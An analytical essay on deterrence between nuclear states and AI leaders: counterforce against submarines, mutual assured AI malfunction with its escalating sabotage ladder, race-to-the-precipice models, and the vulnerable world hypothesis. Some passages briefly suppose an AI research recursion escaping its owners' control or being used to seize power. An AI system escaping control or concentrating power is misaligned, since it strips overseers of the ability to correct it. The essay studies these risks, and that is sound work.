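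The opposing argument is that a weaker state has more reason to back down, because it would fare worse in a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) links this argument to brinkmanship, a contest in which each side lets the risk of war rise until one gives in. Carnegie Endowment (2023) quotes the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who write that neither superpower "was willing to risk falling behind."

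Kroenig's mechanism works if the two sides' losses in a war differ in a way that leaders notice, but Jervis is right if both losses are simply catastrophic. In an invented example, two states want a prize worth 10 to each, and in a war the stronger would lose 100 and the weaker 200. The stronger state gains by standing firm as long as the risk of war is below about 9 percent, and the weaker state only below about 5 percent, so the weaker one gives in first. If the losses are instead 1,000 and 1,100, the limits are 0.99 and 0.90 percent, and neither state could tell these apart in a real crisis. If the weaker state also values the prize at 20, its limit rises to 1.8 percent and the stronger one gives in first.

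Kroenig analyzed 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states. He found that states with nuclear superiority, meaning a larger arsenal than their opponent's, were more likely to achieve their goals.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached what looks like the opposite result. They studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. States make compellent threats to get a target to change the status quo, for instance by giving up territory, and deterrent threats to keep a target from changing it. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that compellent threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argue that coercion works when the challenger can seize what it wants or can punish the target without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons are poor tools for both.

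The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kroenig compares larger and smaller arsenals when both sides have nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compare having nuclear weapons with not having them, and many of the targets have none. A state that keeps what it already holds may count as a winner in the first study, but it has made no compellent threat and so adds no case to the second. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which describes the second dataset, explains that older collections of crises and disputes did not separate compellent threats from deterrent ones.

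On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig objected that the threats dataset must be faulty, because conventional military power and the stakes of a crisis predicted success poorly. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered there, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that signals sent during the crisis predicted the outcome better, as current bargaining theory suggests they should. Their answer seems reasonable, since a surprising result is weak evidence of bad data. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, raises a better objection. A nuclear state can take something, as Russia did in Ukraine, and rely on its arsenal to discourage resistance, so it may never need to make a demand.

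Kroenig's result also has a statistical weakness. Higgins points out in *Survivability Not Superiority* that the data include each pair of states twice, once from each side. The 52 observations are therefore only 26 pairings, and if one side won, we can usually infer the other's result. The superior and inferior states also rarely resemble each other in other relevant respects. Researchers must therefore extrapolate to estimate how, say, a conventionally weak state would have done with the larger arsenal, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. In the re-analysis, the factor consistently associated with victory was an assured second-strike capability.

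That finding fits Brodie and Wohlstetter better than it fits a simple count of warheads, though it comes from the same small set of crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) gives another reason the results conflict. Crises follow different logics, so an average across them depends on which cases are included. Superiority could matter a good deal when one side is tempted to strike first and very little when neither is.

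### Technology can reopen the question

Lieber and Press think that the theory of the nuclear revolution too readily assumes that arsenals can survive an attack. They study counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. Russian forces had shrunk and decayed since the Cold War, while American missiles had become more accurate. In 2017 they argued that arsenals in general were becoming easier to destroy, because greater accuracy makes hardened silos less safe and better sensors make it easier to find mobile missiles and submarines.

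In the table above, this corresponds to the attacker finding the submarines. The defender still has its 200 warheads and has made no mistake, but it has lost its second-strike capability. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites Lieber and Press among several scholars who find that states have long tried to make their rivals' forces less survivable. Those efforts would make little sense if a state that had crossed the threshold could never fall back below it.

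A president would need much more assurance to order a first strike than a successful strike in a model provides. The attacker has to find nearly everything at once, on the first attempt and without rehearsal. If the defender has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it has only a 36 percent chance of destroying them all, as in the earlier 20-step calculation. The defender can also respond by adding decoys, moving its launchers more often or building more submarines. Counterforce technology, possibly including AI-assisted tracking, could still change behaviour well before it made a disarming first strike possible, because a state that fears for its arsenal has reason to keep it ready to launch at very short notice.

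### Small arsenals and new entrants

If a modest surviving force is enough, small states can deter large ones. Kenneth Waltz took this further than most in "The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better" (1981). He argued that a few weapons are easy to hide, that an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all, and that the prospect of losing even one or two cities makes governments careful. He concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make war less likely. His argument is about governments with territory to lose, so it gives little reason to think terrorists would be deterred.

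Scott Sagan replied that organisations, not rational states, look after the weapons. Military organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and may neglect the unglamorous work of keeping a force safe and survivable. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his book, describes a case from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the take-off signal instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

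Sagan's evidence comes mostly from the United States, which had more money and experience than most new nuclear powers will have. I think he has the stronger case on accidents, but his evidence doesn't refute Waltz on deterrence. Leaders may be very careful about starting a nuclear war and still own weapons that could go off by mistake. Brodie had a similar worry in 1946, when he wrote that the most dangerous situation would arise if the military authorities failed to adapt their thinking to the bomb. He recalled that the ships at Pearl Harbor had almost no protection against aircraft because admirals had spent years denying that ships needed any.

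North Korea is the best recent test of what a small nuclear force can achieve. It first tested a nuclear device in 2006 and a missile able to reach the American mainland in 2017. Most public estimates give it a few dozen warheads, against several thousand for the United States. An American attack now carries some risk to American cities, which it did not before. But North Korea could already threaten Seoul with artillery, and in 1994 the United States considered bombing the North's main nuclear site and decided against it. The bomb therefore reinforced an existing deterrent. It has not enabled North Korea to end sanctions or get American troops out of South Korea. This roughly fits what Sechser and Fuhrmann would predict, which is that nuclear weapons help a weak state resist demands much more than they help it make others comply.

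### The crises that never happened

All of these studies share a problem because crises are not a random sample of disputes. Downes and Glaser (2024) explain in *Compelling with the Bomb* that states decide whether to confront an opponent or concede by weighing the benefits against the risks. The states that remain as a crisis escalates are therefore likely to be similar in commitment and capability. If a superior and an inferior state had 100 disputes, for example, the inferior state might quietly give way in 80 of them, before any crisis occurred. The other 20 might become crises, with each side winning ten. A researcher who counted only crises would then find that superiority made no difference, although the superior state got what it wanted in 90 of the 100 disputes.

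The bias could also run the other way, if superior states avoid crises over the issues their rivals care about most. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that their result holds after they correct for selection, but any such correction depends on assumptions about disputes that left no record. Case studies help a little, since archives sometimes show a government deciding not to press a demand, but they can't add many cases because there has been only one nuclear monopoly and only about ten states have ever built the bomb.

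No state has ever attempted a disarming strike on another's nuclear arsenal. There is fairly good evidence that extra warheads eventually stop mattering and that new technology can make an existing force less safe. The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack is much less certain. Rovere thought ten bombs would deter the Soviet Union, while Brodie used 2,000 in his illustration, and no government has tested either number.

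## Deterrence between states that hold advanced AI

Adding bombs to a nuclear arsenal eventually brings little benefit, which is why Brodie thought 6,000 bombs were hardly better than 2,000. AI may have no level at which more capability stops helping. A state that already writes good malware and designs good drones still gains from doing both better than its rival, and in such contests the leader can keep its edge however capable both sides become.

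Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the recent debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), focuses on the gap in capability between two states rather than the level either has reached. If the United States built a superintelligence a week before China did, that lead alone would not make the United States supreme. For that, China's systems would have to fall far behind in capability.

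A large AI lead might leave a nuclear-armed rival poorer and weaker but still able to refuse demands. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough. Whether an AI lead changes the relation between two nuclear powers therefore depends mostly on whether it can take away the weaker one's second-strike capability.

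### Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear rival?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could block retaliation. It could find and destroy all of the other side's weapons, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept whatever the other side launches.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that satellites with lasers could detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

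Winter-Levy doubts that using drones to track missile submarines would work. The drones have little endurance, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number. The other side would also respond, for example by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines from decoys. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. A temporary advantage does have a precedent, since the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisier and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so tracking its submarines was never enough to disarm it.

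Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which they can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. Radar works on land, and a launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker finds it. Mobile launchers therefore look more vulnerable to better surveillance than submarines do, although Lalwani thinks the two problems are similar.

There is less evidence that an attack on command networks could work. Delaney notes that states can keep these networks physically separate from all others. Pimpale is generally much more worried, but he also thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely. He suggests, however, that AI could find flaws that would delay a warning or make people doubt it. States can also prepare for losing contact with their forces. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has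 been destroyed.

Pimpale's main argument is about the cost of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence can't keep up. If AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor costs $100,000, the leading state can afford to stop every missile. But that example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, while Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware for the mid-2030s. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile. A much richer state might still win at that price, but its advantage would come from its wealth.

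Even the tenfold fall in cost looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. He finds that research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending at two rocket companies, and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total. For the tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. That helps his case, but probably not enough, because somebody still has to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

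The three methods work better together than alone. In a hypothetical example, a state has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, which gives it an 81 percent chance of destroying all four. If one survives, it could carry up to 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, and a missile defence that stops 90 percent of them would let up to 20 through. The attacker therefore runs a one-in-five risk of losing perhaps 20 cities, even though both of its systems are far better than anything known to exist. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, similarly summarises the guests' view as being that even a 95 percent effective first strike would be a gamble.

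The attacker would also have to trust a system that nobody had tried in war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

All of this assumes that the weaker state has time to respond. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The tenfold figure is a premise, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues say that nobody can yet soundly project AI's effect on science. Still, the scenario shows that the reassuring estimates depend on the speed of research. A navy can counter one new sensor with a quieter propeller, but it may not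 manage to counter ten in the time it takes to build a submarine.

Pimpale expects governments that merely fear losing their deterrent to build more warheads and to rely more on launching at the first warning.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A follower that fears for its arsenal could also attack the cause, its rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) centre *Superintelligence Strategy* on this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

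The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including weapons that defeat a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from American assurances. A state would most likely get that far ahead through what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A recursion might also escape its owner's control, so even allies would have reason to object.

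Rivals can act on these fears because AI projects are vulnerable. Data centres are huge and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is weak, and a few suppliers make the best chips. A government that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail and therefore prefer to negotiate.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. Delaney's list, which draws on the original paper and on his own thinking, runs roughly as follows:

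- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- covert sabotage, such as cutting cables or damaging grid connections;
- assassination of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies;
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, or a nuclear explosion high above the country to destroy its electronics.

A state would normally start at the top of this list, which gives the other side time to work out how serious the state is about its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think the arrangement would be more stable if governments told each other in advance which projects would provoke which response, and let others verify how their data centres are being used. They also want states to avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer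 people.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. States threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it can do harm, as Hendrycks and Khoja say America did with Iran's nuclear programme, instead of threatening punishment after an attack. The saboteur therefore has to be willing to attack and able to see and reach its target at the right time, but it doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike.

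### Objections to the sabotage threat

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, find that MAIM lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. The leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research effort is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without an exact one. For example, the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Their reply is convincing about ambiguity in general but weaker for the line they propose. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising from about a quarter to 100 percent, a rival would have trouble identifying the month when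 it became intolerable.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal allows. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are running AI for customers or using it to design more advanced AI. Pruet and colleagues also worry that AI might make important military discoveries in a small data centre, with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spies at first and on inspections later. They also say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. That's true, but it is a bigger problem for a plan that depends on timely sabotage.

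Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could spread its training over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind, and that a rival would see it as a sign of hostile intent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if such hardening succeeds anyway, cyberattacks no longer work, missiles are the only threat left, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable.

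Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise what is probably the most damaging objection. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is also what it loses if it defies the threat and is attacked, so it may as well try. To use invented numbers, suppose that winning the race is worth 100, and that stopping and having the project destroyed are both worth 0. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, trying is worth 20 on average, which is better than stopping. If a failed attempt loses the state a further 30, through wasted money and the risk of war, trying is worth −4 and the threat works. Deterring a determined state therefore requires some loss beyond the programme itself, and most of the possible sources of that loss make war more likely.

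Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that keeps developing AI, because the state must spend resources on protection, which reveals its intentions. This is a more modest claim than saying the threat would deter the state. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that sabotage would slow AI development only temporarily.

A follower's threat to attack the leader's data centres may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. The follower would attack because it fears that superintelligence will cancel its nuclear deterrent, but until that happens the leader's own nuclear deterrent protects its data centres. The follower would therefore have to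 accept an immediate risk of nuclear war to avoid a later and more speculative loss. Governments might do that if they were very sure of the loss, but an essay about superintelligence would presumably not convince them.

A rival can narrow the gap less violently by stealing a model's weights, which destroys nothing and which the victim may not notice for months. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the MAIM proposal counts such theft as a sort of sabotage because it reduces the leader's relative advantage. A thief with far fewer chips than the leader would still run fewer copies of the model.

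RAND researchers have since looked for alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little, an approach inspired by the Cold War measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. If only the leader becomes resilient, the follower loses its means of sabotage and gets nothing in return. If both do, each can survive an attack, but neither can stop the other from pulling ahead.

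### How the gap affects safety

A race can be dangerous even if nobody attacks anyone, because a developer can save time by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this with several teams trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

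A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going slightly below *s* − Δ. The follower would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind. It overtakes if

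*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. For example, with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose *s* = 0.6 would lose to a follower that chose a safety level just under 0.5, because the follower would get about 0.5 by overtaking and only 0.3 by staying behind. At *s* = 0.2, the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows the chance of disaster if the leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead.

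| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bigger gap makes the race safer in this model, because the leader can use its advantage to be more cautious. Reducing enmity has the same effect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information can increase the danger, because teams that know exactly how close the race is have a stronger reason to take fewer precautions. This challenges the hope that transparency will calm a rivalry, but it doesn't refute MAIM's case for inspections, since the model has no agreements that inspectors could enforce.

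The comforting result about large gaps depends on the best-placed team always winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines risky technology races between states. In a real race of that kind, luck would also matter. In an invented example, the leader is always careful, and a follower with enmity of 0.9 has a 10 percent chance of winning if it is careful too. If it is reckless, it has a 40 percent chance, but half of its victories end in disaster. The follower gets 0.19 on average from being careful and 0.26 from being reckless, so it gambles, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. With enmity of 0.5, being careful is better, at 0.55 against 0.50. If the more hostile follower is so far behind that it would win only 2 percent of the time even by being reckless, it still gambles, but the chance of disaster is only 1 percent.

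A state moderately far behind the leader may be the most dangerous follower. A state much further behind can do little harm by rushing its own project, and it has more reason to consider attacking the leader's.

### When the follower attacks

Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind the leader in AI and can either attack the leader's AI capability or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the follower loses by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may seem less bad than waiting.

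Suppose, for illustration, that the follower would lose 30 units by attacking and 100 if the leader came to dominate it. With gradual progress, the follower puts the chance of domination at 10 percent, so its expected loss from waiting is 10 and it waits. With abrupt progress, the chance is 60 percent and the expected loss from waiting is 60, so an attack that is sure to work is the better choice. But if the attack works only half the time, the follower loses 30 by attacking and still faces a 30 percent chance of domination, for a total expected loss of 60, the same as if it waited. The choice therefore depends as much on the reliability of sabotage as on the size of the threat, and nobody knows how reliable sabotage would be.

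The same paper gives an example of how an advantage could appear abruptly even if computing power grows smoothly. In some military situations, a move looks good until one thinks, say, eight decisions ahead, so a planner that sees only seven ahead falls into a trap that one seeing eight would avoid. A state with more computing power for planning could set traps that its rival can't detect. That would be a new option in the strict sense, though the rival could limit the damage by avoiding complicated operations or keeping larger reserves.

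*RAND's Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game, beginning with a single round. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. This prediction is gloomier than MAIM's, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to be enough. In a separate RAND model, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks, such as losing control of the system. Much then depends on governments' beliefs, which may differ even about the same technology. In the numerical example, a follower might attack because it puts the chance of domination at 60 percent when it is really 10.

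### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025) that the assumptions behind racing undermine the case for it. A government that wants to race usually believes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is right and a rival state can see it too, the rival has strong reason to stop the project by force. A system strong enough to defeat a great power might also be too strong for its makers to control. If they do control it, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's institutions. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises these three risks as great-power conflict, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

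Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is closer to a trust problem than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, while in a trust problem each prefers restraint if it is confident that the other is also holding back. Inspections can therefore solve a trust problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival has stopped makes a state even more tempted to continue. RAND's single-round model starts from the prisoner's dilemma, and the two analyses differ mainly on how bad winning would be.

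An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world. If AGI breaks nuclear deterrence, countries will take great risks to save their ability to retaliate, and the world will become more dangerous whoever wins.

The trap argument applies to people who expect total victory. It is weaker against a government that races for economic growth or a modest military edge, since rivals may tolerate that. A government could also hope that its rival won't understand what is happening until too late. Wildeford and Delaney consider this possible, because officials may not be confident enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it. That hope would be a poor basis for policy, because the rival has spies and can read the same published essays. Still, Katzke and Futerman's conclusion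 depends on the rival being well informed, and how much the rival would know is one of the main points in dispute.

### A war game

Governments have never faced this choice, so researchers have asked people to role-play it. *Axios' Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, typically played by four teams. Some teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and others represent technology firms.

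In the game, a race usually develops between the firms. They tell governments that safety matters to them, but often give it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI" (the game's term). The game's developers told Axios that they had become more concerned about this outcome over time.

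That is roughly the behaviour MAIM predicts from the follower, but the leader had not backed down beforehand, so deterrence had failed in those games. The players also knew that the game's rules made radically transformative AI possible, a premise that real officials might reject. No player would die if the strike led to nuclear war, which probably made force more attractive. A game can uncover a sequence of moves its designers had not thought of, or show that a plan fails once an opponent responds to it, but the share of games that end in an attack is not an estimate of how likely a real attack is.

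### The marks and the premises

The strategic argument bears most directly on how advanced AI could change the relation between states. If it let one state reliably destroy or block another's nuclear weapons, the weaker state would lose its last means of refusing demands. The stronger state would gain the option of a disarming strike, which no nuclear power has had against a major rival since the early Cold War. MAIM and the Manhattan Trap both also assume a self-reinforcing gap, in which automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one, but neither offers independent evidence for it.

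Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage the American effort enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. These are one researcher's guesses, and the first is about what China would expect, which could be wrong.

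The physical evidence so far favours a nuclear power over an AI leader trying to disarm it, at least while progress is slow enough for the defender to respond. A state without nuclear weapons is in a weaker position. It has no nuclear-armed submarines to hide, and the leader could gain the power to coerce it with a much smaller advantage in AI.

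## Small groups and the spread of destructive capabilities

When deterrence between states works, it does so because each government knows who its rivals are and has a country to lose. Small groups such as gangs and cults are far weaker than any government, but they pose a different kind of danger because they are much more numerous than states, most are hard to identify, and a few want things that hardly any government wants. Because of the access effect, a dangerous capability that only a leading developer can afford today may reach thousands of these groups later.

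### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

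In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", physics differs in one way: a nuclear bomb can be made from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, which helps explain why only nine states have them. Suppose Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered the easy method instead. He could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. In the optimistic version, after the first cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and raid private homes, but some people would have hidden supplies. In the pessimistic version, societies split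 into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly themselves. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

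He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Why they do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few of the many people able to | Unusual motives, such as hatred, extortion or delusion | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors | Incentives that would move most people in their position | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | A great many actors, each doing slight damage | Money and convenience | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
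| 0 | People using a technology with a hidden danger | They believe the benefits outweigh the risks | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

The rivalry between nuclear states is closest to Type 2a, and secure retaliatory forces on both sides make an attack less likely. Those forces do not reduce the Type 1 risk, which arises when a destructive capability spreads so widely that it reaches people with extraordinary motives. The risk from a weak actor can therefore have a different cause and need a different remedy from the risk from a strong actor, even if both use the same weapon.

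A technology that does more damage per use can create a Type 1 vulnerability even if it is harder to make and use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough, and Bostrom expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. This warning matters because Bostrom's general remedy for black balls of this type is real-time surveillance of the whole world. Whoever ran that system would have a great deal of power over everyone else, so a defence against the weakest actors could create the concentration of power that people fear from the strongest.

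### The arithmetic of many actors

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a large population of weak actors can be more dangerous than one strong actor. Suppose a single leader has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that 10,000 small groups each have a 0.01 percent chance, a hundred times less, and that what one group does has no effect on the others. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a year is

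1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63 percent

| Number of actors | Yearly chance for each | At least one catastrophe in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The comparison assumes that every catastrophe is equally bad. A leader that lost control of an advanced AI system, or used it to seize power, might do far more harm than any small group could. If the leader's catastrophe were a hundred times worse, the expected harm from the two would be the same.

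The calculation also assumes that the groups' chances of success are independent, which is doubtful. They may all depend on the same thing, such as an open-weight model good enough to help them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a model exists. If it does, each of the 10,000 groups has a 0.1 percent chance of success per year, and if it doesn't, none can succeed. The average chance for each group is still 0.01 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is now about 10 percent. If the model does exist, though, the expected number of catastrophes that year is about ten.

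More worryingly, imitation means that the groups' chances of carrying out an attack are not independent. Bostrom points out that after one such attack everybody would know it could be done, so a first success could raise the chance for every remaining group.

The estimate's other weakness is its assumption about access. The figure of 10,000 should count only groups that can get the capability and have some chance of using it, and most people who download a model have no wish to kill anyone. If controls limited the capability to 100 of the 10,000 groups, the yearly chance would fall to 1 percent, the same as the leader's. But the controls would have to keep out the groups most likely to use it, because a rule that stopped 9,900 hobbyists and missed 100 determined terrorists would barely reduce the risk.

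The arithmetic shows that small individual risks can add up to a large one. It is not evidence that 10,000 such groups exist, or that their chances are near 0.01 percent.

### Why threats lose their force

The threat of punishment deters attackers who expect to be identified, have something to lose and want to avoid the consequences. Small groups may meet none of these conditions.

Suppose an attacker values success at 10 and would lose 100 if the victim identified them. A missile launched from a known country is easy to trace, so if the chance of identification is 90 percent, the expected loss is 90 and the attacker doesn't launch. If a small group working through other people's computers faces only a 5 percent chance, its expected loss is 5 and it attacks. The victim could threaten harsher retaliation, but a group with no territory, few assets and a willingness to die has little for the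 victim to destroy.

An attacker who wants the harm itself is harder still to deter. Governments usually see war as harmful, but a cult that hopes to bring about the end of the world may see retaliation, or a war started by mistake, as a way to achieve its goal.

Even people who are willing to die in an attack may want to avoid being arrested before they can carry it out, so police work can influence a group that no threat of retaliation would deter. The best-documented example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

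### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, this defeat seems to have led the cult to try to start the apocalypse rather than prepare to survive it. The fullest study of its weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They interviewed leading members, some of them on death row.

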